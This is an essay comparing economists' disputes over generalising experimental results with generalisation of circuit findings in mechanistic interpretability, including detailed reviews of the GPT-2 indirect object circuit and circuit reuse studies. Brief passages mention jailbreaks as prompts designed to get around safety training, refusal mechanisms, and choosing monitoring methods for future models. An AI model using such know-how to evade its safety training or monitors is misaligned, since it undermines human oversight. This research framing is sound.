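Medicine has the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials reported success. Wennberg and colleagues (1998), cited by Allcott, found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some patients there.

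This weakens Imbens's advice that California officials should raise their estimate of a policy's benefit after positive results in three other places. Those results count for less if all three places hosted a study because the policy was likely to work there. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials allow an unbiased forecast for the whole United States, because the participating utilities also differed from the rest in ways his data didn't capture. However, he found that trial results from other sites still predicted a site's effect better than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself. That supports Imbens's decision to put internal validity first.

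### The same contract from two employers

Opower's programme stayed much the same from place to place. A trial in Kenya instead compared similar schools where different organisations ran the same programme.

Contract teachers work for a fixed term, at much lower pay than civil-service teachers, and in principle must perform well to stay on. In trials in western Kenya and India, they had raised pupils' test scores, and in 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would fund such posts. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial run as part of the government's pilot. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group received no extra teacher. Schools in the second received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, and schools in the third received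 one through the Ministry of Education, under identical contracts and rules.

The programme ran for 17 months. Test scores in the charity's schools rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the schools with no extra teacher, while the gain in the ministry's schools was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These figures adjust for scores before the trial, when the ministry's schools happened to be ahead. Without that adjustment, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.12. Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random assignment, so the adjustment is reasonable, but the result is less secure than its frequent use as a cautionary tale suggests.

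Differences in the teachers' age, sex and qualifications explained little of the gap, so reweighting by those characteristics would not have predicted it. Administration may have contributed, since the ministry paid salaries about three months late on average, compared with two for the charity, and was less likely to send anyone to check on the school.

Bold and colleagues put more weight on politics. In October 2010, before the trial had finished, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and later went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all of them permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those working for the ministry thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those working for the charity. Teachers who expected a permanent job anyway would have had less reason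 to work hard under a fixed-term contract. The gap between the two employers was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no recorded contact with the union or the 18,000 other contract teachers. This contact was not random, so Bold and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

If they are right, the case fits the critics' argument closely. The charity's estimate was correct, but it depended on what teachers believed about their contracts, and trying to expand the programme changed those beliefs. No survey of schools before the expansion could have supplied the right weights. But an experiment did expose the problem, and researchers can do the same elsewhere by varying whatever they suspect will change when a programme grows.

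The trial also varied pay, hiring, and whether the committees of parents and staff that oversee each school received training. Among the ministry's schools, those with higher pay, committee training and central hiring gained 0.53 standard deviations. Only four schools had this combination, so the figure justifies little more than another trial. The national programme did not include the committee training.

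### Testing a structural model against an experiment

A structural model could represent the Kenyan teachers' expectations and predict what happens if those expectations change. Attanasio and Blair (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, think economists use such models too little. They want researchers to test the models against randomised trials, then use those that pass to predict the effects of other policies or of the same policy elsewhere. They add that a model can show how a programme worked. In one trial, a scheme to stimulate young children improved their skills. According to a structural model, the gain came from parents investing more in their children, not from a change in how that investment produced skills. Anyone planning the scheme in another country would then know to ask whether parents there would respond the same way.

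Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997 and gave poor families cash on certain conditions, shows what a model can add to a trial. For the evaluation, 320 villages chosen at random from 506 received the programme first, and the other 186 waited two years. Some people feared shopkeepers would take part of the money by raising prices, but several studies found no significant difference in average prices between the two groups.

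Orazio Attanasio and Elena Pastorino (2018) noticed that staples such as rice and beans cost less per unit in larger quantities. They built a model of how sellers set these discounts, and it predicted that the grants would make them steeper. As predicted, the experiment's data showed that prices had risen for small purchases and fallen for large ones. The average stayed about the same, so comparing average prices could not reveal this effect.

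This is only weak evidence that the model would work in a new setting, because Attanasio and Pastorino estimated it on data from the same villages. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used a stricter test in their 2006 study of Mexican school subsidies. They fitted their model without the treated group's outcomes, then compared its predictions with the experimental results. Passing such a test would be a good reason to trust a model's forecast for a somewhat larger or smaller subsidy in similar villages. Using the model in another country would also require assuming that families there have the same preferences and face the same constraints, except where the model allows for differences. Reweighting assumes that effects within each group stay the same, whereas a structural model assumes that the causes of those effects stay the same. The structural model's assumption may be more plausible, but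 it still needs checking in the new setting.

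## How far the economists' dispute applies to neural networks

Circuit studies resemble the narrow experiments in the economists' dispute, because researchers intervene in one network, on one kind of prompt, and measure what changes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a circuit finding can be less certain than the result of a good economic experiment, and because researchers can often repeat a circuit experiment on a different network.

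Interpretability researchers have borrowed from economics only in general terms. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want the field to state the assumptions behind each causal claim, as economists do, but they don't adopt instrumental variables or any other specific method. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite econometrics as a field that worked out when evidence can settle a causal question. Neither paper compares a circuit finding with a local average treatment effect, or discusses what would correspond to compliers or a structural model. The comparisons below on these points go beyond both papers, and some are loose.

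### A circuit result as an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. In most circuit work, it is the average change in a metric when the researcher sets part of a network to a chosen value. Write $M$ for the network, $D$ for the distribution of prompts, $C$ for the component, $a$ for the value and $m$ for the metric. Then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,m(M_{C \leftarrow a}, x) - m(M, x)\,\right]$$

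where $M_{C \leftarrow a}$ is the network with $C$ held at $a$. In patching, $a$ comes from a corrupted prompt, so the average is over pairs of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a connection in this way, and stress that it is not a fixed property of the connection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ablating a head lowers a model's accuracy by 60 percentage points on prompts from the researcher's template and by 10 points on all other prompts. If prompts like the template make up 5% of the model's use, the overall loss is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10 = 12.5 points. Both 60 and 12.5 are correct, but for different distributions of prompts. Testing more template prompts would make the estimate of 60 more precise but no closer to 12.5, just as a larger sample doesn't turn the effect on compliers into the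 effect on everyone. For another group of users who send such prompts 40% of the time, the same ablation in the same network would lower accuracy by 30 points.

The other terms matter too. If an ablation cuts the logit difference from 4 to 1 on every prompt, the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, so accuracy in choosing between them doesn't change. The result can also depend on the value $a$, as it did in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, and on $M$, which changes whenever someone retrains the network.

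An average can also hide wide variation within one task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that many automated searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

### Whether the narrow finding is well identified

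An estimate of an ablation's average effect is more reliable than almost any estimate in economics. Nobody can observe the same man's earnings both with and without military service, which is why Angrist needed the draft lottery. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and keep everything else identical. In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues call this effect identified, meaning that the evidence determines a single value.

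They do not claim that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located. When a network has redundant pathways, circuits built from different pathways can all pass a faithfulness test, so the researcher has no basis for calling any one of them "the" circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations can fit one behaviour. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 possible interpretations as a set of logic gates.

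Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that matched each one's intermediate steps. One algorithm combines "A or B" with "not both", while the other combines "A without B" with "B without A". They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, that behaved exactly as required when the researchers intervened.

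Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts prove that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they are weak evidence of how many explanations would fit a language model. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, so there is little evidence to separate one explanation from another. Language allows far more varied tests. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who believes it disappears should show why.

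In the 2026 paper on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in three language models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one.

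When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase average leaves out the verb task. Oddly, resampling old prompts seems to change a circuit more than rewording them does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than its exact connections.

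Changes to the search method could have a much larger effect. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the search produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. They shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. One would expect this if a language model had several valid circuits for one task.

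Some of the other instability is less informative. On the indirect object task, every circuit found in that Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good explanation. The overlap measure also counts all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core if the connections around it vary. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are valid. It may come from too few prompts or from errors in the approximation, which better methods could reduce, whereas no amount of data would resolve true non-identifiability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

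Circuit papers often leave readers to work out what would have to be true for their claims to hold. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- the chosen components account for all the causal pathways
- patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit
- the metric reflects the property of interest

Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen to cover several interpretability methods, and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, instead of explaining why the evidence supported the causal claim. The sample was small and had only one coder. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers in a second audit had an assumptions section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which would rarely show whether a paper had one.

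The economists debated how far to generalise from an estimate that was credible for the people it covered. Their trade-off needs adjusting for circuit studies, where the effect is highly credible but the claim about the mechanism may be uncertain even for the prompts and network studied.

### Compliers and structural models

An ablation always takes effect on the component it targets, so a circuit study has no compliers in the strict sense. The nearest counterpart comes from the choice of corrupted prompt. The draft lottery was informative only about men whose status it changed, and a corrupted prompt is likewise informative only about components that respond to the change in wording. Two corrupted prompts can therefore give different results that are both correct, as two instruments can. The parallel is loose because an instrument determines which people are studied, while a corrupted prompt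 determines which information is studied. Economists also usually can't tell which individuals are compliers, whereas an interpretability researcher can measure the effect on every prompt.

The prompt template is more like the site of a trial. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because a short rule solves it. If researchers tend to choose such tasks, published circuits may be tidier than those behind most of a model's behaviour, which would be a form of Allcott's site-selection bias.

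The assumption about dormant circuits has a closer match in economics, where an instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Similarly, a patch must affect the output only through the pathway under study. Lin and Liu cite work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which this assumption failed. Patching an apparently correct direction in a network's activations changed its behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The change in behaviour alone therefore did not show that the network normally used the first direction.

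The counterpart of a structural model is an account of the algorithm that the network runs. For instance, the rule of discarding the repeated name predicts how the network will respond to untested prompts, much as a model of students' choices predicts enrolment at a new tuition fee. Circuit researchers therefore share something with both sides of the economists' dispute, because they use experimental methods but aim to supply the knowledge of mechanisms that Deaton and Heckman found missing from narrow estimates.

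Economists have to guess the equations that govern people's choices, whereas a researcher with a network's weights already has all its equations. In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues note that a network and its distribution of inputs together form a complete causal model. That model is far too large to understand. They propose treating an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network and judging it by how accurately it answers a stated set of causal questions. An explanation that answers questions about template prompts well may still fail on other questions.

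Researchers who find an algorithm in one network also can't predict from that alone which other networks will learn it. They would need a theory of how architecture, data and initial parameters lead to particular mechanisms. Trott thinks progress on generalisation consists in mapping the design of models to the mechanisms that emerge in them. Such a mapping comes closer to what structural economists want, because it would identify what stays the same when conditions change.

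### When researchers can measure again

The economists' dispute applies only in part to neural networks, mainly because interpretability researchers can often test whether a finding transfers instead of debating it. Economists extrapolate largely because they can't run an experiment everywhere they need an answer. Someone who wonders whether a result from GPT-2 small holds in Llama can download Llama and repeat the ablation. A researcher with a representative sample of a model's real prompts could measure the 12.5-point loss directly, without working out how the effect varies between kinds of prompt.

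Automated circuit discovery makes this argument stronger. If software can find the circuit for a given task in each new model, a theory of which circuits transfer may seem unnecessary. Trott replies that such a theory would still be valuable because knowing what makes two networks alike is part of understanding them. He adds that automated searches would produce results for huge numbers of networks, and that researchers would need a vocabulary to describe their similarities and differences. These are good reasons for researchers who study neural networks in general to want a theory, but they are less persuasive for someone who only needs to know whether to trust one model and can test it directly.

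Trott considers a related objection, that interpretability should describe individual networks rather than look for general laws. He accepts that generalisation wouldn't matter in that case, but points out that the field has long aimed to find universal circuits.

There are at least three situations where someone needs an answer and can't get it by measuring again:

- **Closed weights.** Outside researchers can't ablate components of a model if its developer gives them access only to its outputs.
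- **Future models.** A developer may have to choose a monitoring method before training the model it will monitor.
- **Unforeseen prompts.** Even with full access, researchers can only test prompts that they have. They can't run an ablation on a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, before anyone has thought of it.

The computation required can also be an obstacle. An exact measurement takes two runs of the network for every connection and prompt, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard carried it out only in GPT-2 small. Researchers who use a faster approximation in a larger model add the noise described above, so they are not repeating exactly the same measurement.

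Few networks are suitable for research on transfer, because most developers don't release checkpoints (copies saved during training) or versions of a model trained from different seeds. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, because commercial and research interests determine which ones exist. He argues that these limits make generalisation harder to study but no less important, and that open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 allow some of this research.

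### What counts as the same circuit

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a study that identifies two heads for tracking noun phrases, which attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox". They are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a small model with six layers of four heads each. Because head numbers are arbitrary, a claim that could carry over to another network must describe the heads in some other way. Here are his five axes of correspondence applied to this example, with invented claims:

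| Axis | Claim about another network | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some of its heads attach adjectives to nouns | Ablate them and look for the same errors |
| Positional | They sit about two-thirds of the way through the layers | Compare their depth |
| Developmental | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training | Examine checkpoints |
| Relational | They receive information from heads that attend to the previous token | Trace the connections |
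| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights | Compare the weights geometrically |

Each claim needs further detail, such as whether position means absolute or relative depth. Layer 4 of a six-layer model corresponds to layer 4 of a twelve-layer model in absolute depth, but to layer 8 in relative depth. Networks can also match more closely on one axis than on another. When Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, retrained networks were more alike in when these heads appeared during training than in where they appeared in the network.

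Trott grants that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing, and compares this with evolution, where different organisms achieve the same end by different means. But he defends the other axes as additional evidence. If two circuits have the same function and also develop at the same time, there is more reason to think they are alike. If they develop at different times, researchers can ask whether some other difference between the networks explains the timing.

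Matching functions across networks is hard because researchers measure function through an estimand. Two heads might have equal effects on template prompts but very different effects on other prompts. A fair comparison requires the same prompts, replacement values and metric, or at least values and metrics with the same meaning in both networks.

If one small network has 85 perfect circuits, a search could return different circuits from two identical copies of it. So before concluding that two networks work differently, a researcher needs to know how much the results vary across repeated searches of the same network.

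### Stating the claim, and the pragmatic objection

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the original claims were stronger than the evidence. They ask researchers to state the estimand, the intervention class (the manipulations that the claim is about) and the equivalence class (the explanations that fit the evidence equally well). In the XOR network, for example, the 85 perfect circuits are in the same equivalence class if perfect accuracy is the only test.

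They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in one layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can read refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer causes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect, at least for the prompts and replacements tested. This still doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. Stating the claim precisely would tell readers which of these conclusions they can rely on.

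Joshi and colleagues treat questions about individual cases separately. One such question is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. They consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the change is fully specified, because anyone with the weights can make it and rerun the prompt. It is much harder to design a change that alters only one concept, such as harmfulness.

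To see how common overstatement is, they reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That estimate is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may not intend causally.

The main objection to their proposal is that explanations only need to be useful. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable substitutes for a larger goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the aim as research that helps with safety problems in today's models. On this view, it matters little that a network has many valid circuits if the one a researcher found helps to predict or control its behaviour.

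Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if the method has picked up something that also matters for the real goal. Otherwise the success may depend on a peculiarity of the test. They cite probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features) that failed when the data changed. In their view, the training data did not determine which features would remain reliable, and an analysis of identifiability could have predicted the failure.

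This is a good argument for testing methods on varied data, including data that differs from the training set in ways likely to occur in use. It is a weaker argument for formal guarantees, which depend on assumptions that may not hold once a model is in use. Proxy tasks share a limitation with Rust's forecasting test for structural models, because researchers can't run them on a model that does not yet exist.

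## The indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, tested on other prompts, tasks and models

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification is one of the best-studied circuits in any language model. Other researchers have since tested it on harder prompts, looked for its parts in a different task, and searched for it in models more than 20 times as large. They usually found the same types of attention head, but the exact heads and connections often changed, and the original account of the algorithm failed on some prompts that look only slightly different from those Wang and colleagues used.

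### The circuit in GPT-2 small

On 100,000 generated prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven types. The table shows what each type does in the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

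| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
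| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the right name if the name movers are disabled |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. In the proposed three-step algorithm, the first three types of head in the table detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads remove it, and the name movers output the remaining name.

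Wang and colleagues found these roles with path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, so it can't separate the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. Path patching replaces only the signal a head sends to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values. They took the replacement signal from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They first looked for heads that acted directly on the logits, and found the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attend, and kept working back towards the input in the same way.

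They also checked the role of each type of head separately. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they fed each one the internal vector for a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one identifying the repeated name and one giving its position in the sentence, and the position signal had the larger effect.

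The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, and every head in it made a difference of at least 1%. It did less well on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, from both the circuit and the model, the two behaved alike. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The account also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP other than the first, but not after losing all of them.

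### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small discards the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so on only 0.4%. Errors rose where the proposed algorithm implies they should, but the algorithm doesn't explain why the model still got most of the harder prompts right.

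Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the model and the circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy", and their TripleIO prompts mention it three times. If taken literally, the algorithm removes both names from a DoubleIO prompt and has no answer left. On a TripleIO prompt, it should choose John if it suppresses the name that occurs most often.

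The circuit did far better than that, and better than the model itself. The last two columns show an extended circuit that Nainani and colleagues built afterwards.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Extended circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 | 0.77 |
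| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 | 0.79 |

A circuit is supposed to explain the model, including its mistakes, so a faithfulness score above 1 counts against the circuit, even though it means the circuit does the task better than the model. At the average logit differences on TripleIO prompts, the model favours the right name by about 3 to 1 and the circuit by about 24 to 1, so anyone who relied on the circuit would expect far fewer errors than the model makes. The circuit's logit difference is too high by 1.95. A circuit with no preference between the names would score zero, yet its logit difference would be closer to the model's.

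The ablation procedure causes the error, because it replaces all signals outside the circuit with averages. The indirect object circuit specifies word positions as well as heads, and it includes the duplicate token and induction heads only where they act at the second "John". That was reasonable for the original prompts, where no other name is repeated. On a DoubleIO prompt, the same heads in the full model also respond to the second "Mary". The test averages away these signals, which lie outside the circuit, and so removes the information that makes the prompt hard. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the signal that "John" is repeated, so they suppress that name and the name movers output "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

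Nainani and colleagues confirmed the explanation by comparing where heads attend. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". When only the circuit runs, it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually answers correctly. The model also does better when the right name comes first, and one of the previous token heads attends mainly to whichever name came first. The three-step algorithm does not account for order. They did not fully work out how the model chooses which name to suppress.

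To build a circuit for the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths. Each extra mention of Mary required ten more connections, two for each of the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, which make up 92% of the 120 in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the 130 in the TripleIO circuit. They also repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts, working back from the output, and found the same important heads at each stage.

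The overlap is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads on all three kinds of prompt. The heads that detect and suppress a repeated "John" do the same to a repeated "Mary". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is a fair description of the heads.

However, the 92% and 85% figures do not measure how accurately the original circuit describes the new prompts. On TripleIO prompts, the 20 added connections cut the circuit's logit difference from 3.174 to 0.974, so a small share of the connections accounts for most of the difference in behaviour. Even the extended circuits miss over a fifth of the model's logit difference, while the original circuit misses about a tenth on the original prompts. Like a local average treatment effect, the original finding was about right only for the cases that produced it.

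Other work on this task also found differences between prompts, according to the literature survey in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits fell into families that matched the prompt templates. The same name mover head could receive quite different internal signals under different templates and still perform the same function.

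### Different circuits that do the same work

If two sets of prompts yield different circuits, the model may be computing the answer in different ways, or the search may have picked out different parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, which was simpler than indirect object identification, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and the first five words again, and then has to produce the target word.

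Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. To find the circuits, they used an automated search that removes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the model's output. They ran the search three times for each condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

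The circuits often looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band. Most of the variation therefore had little to do with word frequency.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then isolated the strict shared core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions. The table shows how much of the circuits this core made up and how much of their accuracy it kept on its own. The last column shows how much accuracy on the other conditions improved when connections found in only one condition were added to the core, as a percentage of the improvement on the condition where they were found.

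| Pythia model | Share of connections in the strict core | Accuracy kept by the strict core | Benefit that carried over to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

The last column shows that connections that seemed specific to one band helped the others almost as much. This is evidence against the idea that larger models use more specialised mechanisms for common and rare words, which the fall from 71% to 14% could suggest. The strict core can also understate how much the conditions share, since it excludes any connection that the search missed in a single condition. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M.

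Their explanation is that larger models have more ways to do the same computation, and the search keeps different ones each time. That fits what Méloux and colleagues found in tiny XOR networks and extends the evidence to language models with over a billion parameters.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

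A more direct test swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. The methods could also detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on separate groups of components, and the same analysis distinguished the two rules.

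These results are a good reason not to infer a different mechanism from low overlap alone, but they don't show that all indirect object prompts share one mechanism. The DoubleIO circuit differs from the original only in the positions that its heads read from, and the search could not have found that difference because it keeps or removes each connection at every word position at once.

The study also found that the strict core's accuracy in the 1.4B model rose by 85 percentage points when researchers kept every outgoing connection from its components instead of only the selected ones. A core can therefore fail almost completely when tested as a set of connections but look nearly perfect when tested as a set of components. Many comparisons between tasks count shared components, so they can't detect this difference.

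### The same heads in a coloured-objects task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) were the first to test the indirect object circuit in detail on another task. The prompts for this task describe three coloured objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and ask for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

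Merullo and colleagues first had to find the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at this larger model and suggested that its behaviour might be more complicated, because some of the heads that directly affected its output didn't attend to the two names. But Merullo and colleagues found all the main stages of the original circuit. One difference was in the negative heads, which lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the negative mover head attends to the wrong name and lowers its score, which helps the model.

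In both tasks, the model detects that a word has occurred before and uses this to decide what to copy. In the coloured-objects task, for example, the repetition of "pencil" in a question about the pencil shows where to look for the colour. The main difference is that repetition determines what the mover heads avoid in the indirect object circuit, but what they copy in the coloured-objects circuit. In the coloured-objects circuit, a different group of heads, the content gatherer heads, passes on this signal.

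Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. The other seven were three inhibition heads and the negative mover, found only in the indirect object circuit, and three content gatherers, found only in the coloured-objects circuit.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours.

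| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

This intervention is useful as a test of the mechanism, but it is not a practical way to fix the model because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover result is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. When Merullo and colleagues redirected them, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and the mover heads' average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are expected from the indirect object circuit, so the link between inhibition and mover heads seems to work on very different input.

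The choice of task limits how far this result generalises. Merullo and colleagues picked coloured objects because they had noticed that its solution resembled the indirect object circuit, which is much like Allcott's site-selection bias. They found less overlap in two other tasks. The indirect object circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components they found for completing a date with a later year, and 4 of the 16 for naming a country's capital.

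The overlap between the two main tasks also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads still acted as mover heads on both tasks, so similar functions may persist even when the individual heads differ. This part of the study was preliminary and did not trace the full circuits.

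### When circuits for unrelated tasks overlap

High overlap between two circuits suggests that their tasks have something in common only if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) casts doubt on whether they do. It compared circuits for six tasks in seven models and found substantial overlap between tasks in every model. The overlap was highest in the Gemma-2 models with the attribution method that Tigges and colleagues used. There, when circuits were drawn from the top 10% of components, any two tasks shared 62% to 100% of the components that appeared in either circuit. The circuits for indirect objects and Boolean logic were identical. By the same measure, two random selections of 10% of the components would share only about 5%.

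The study also tested whether removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit. In circuits drawn from the top 5% of components or more, the damage was usually about the same, so by this test most of those circuits were not specific to their tasks. The exceptions included the indirect object circuit in the Gemma-2 models at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the circuit for addition was specific in most models.

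These results make the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium less impressive, but they don't overturn it. Merullo and colleagues selected a small set of attention heads by tracing paths, and they did find low overlap for less similar tasks that way. The overlap reported in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also depends on the method. A second attribution method gave an average overlap of about 0.38 at one setting and almost zero at another, which produced smaller circuits.

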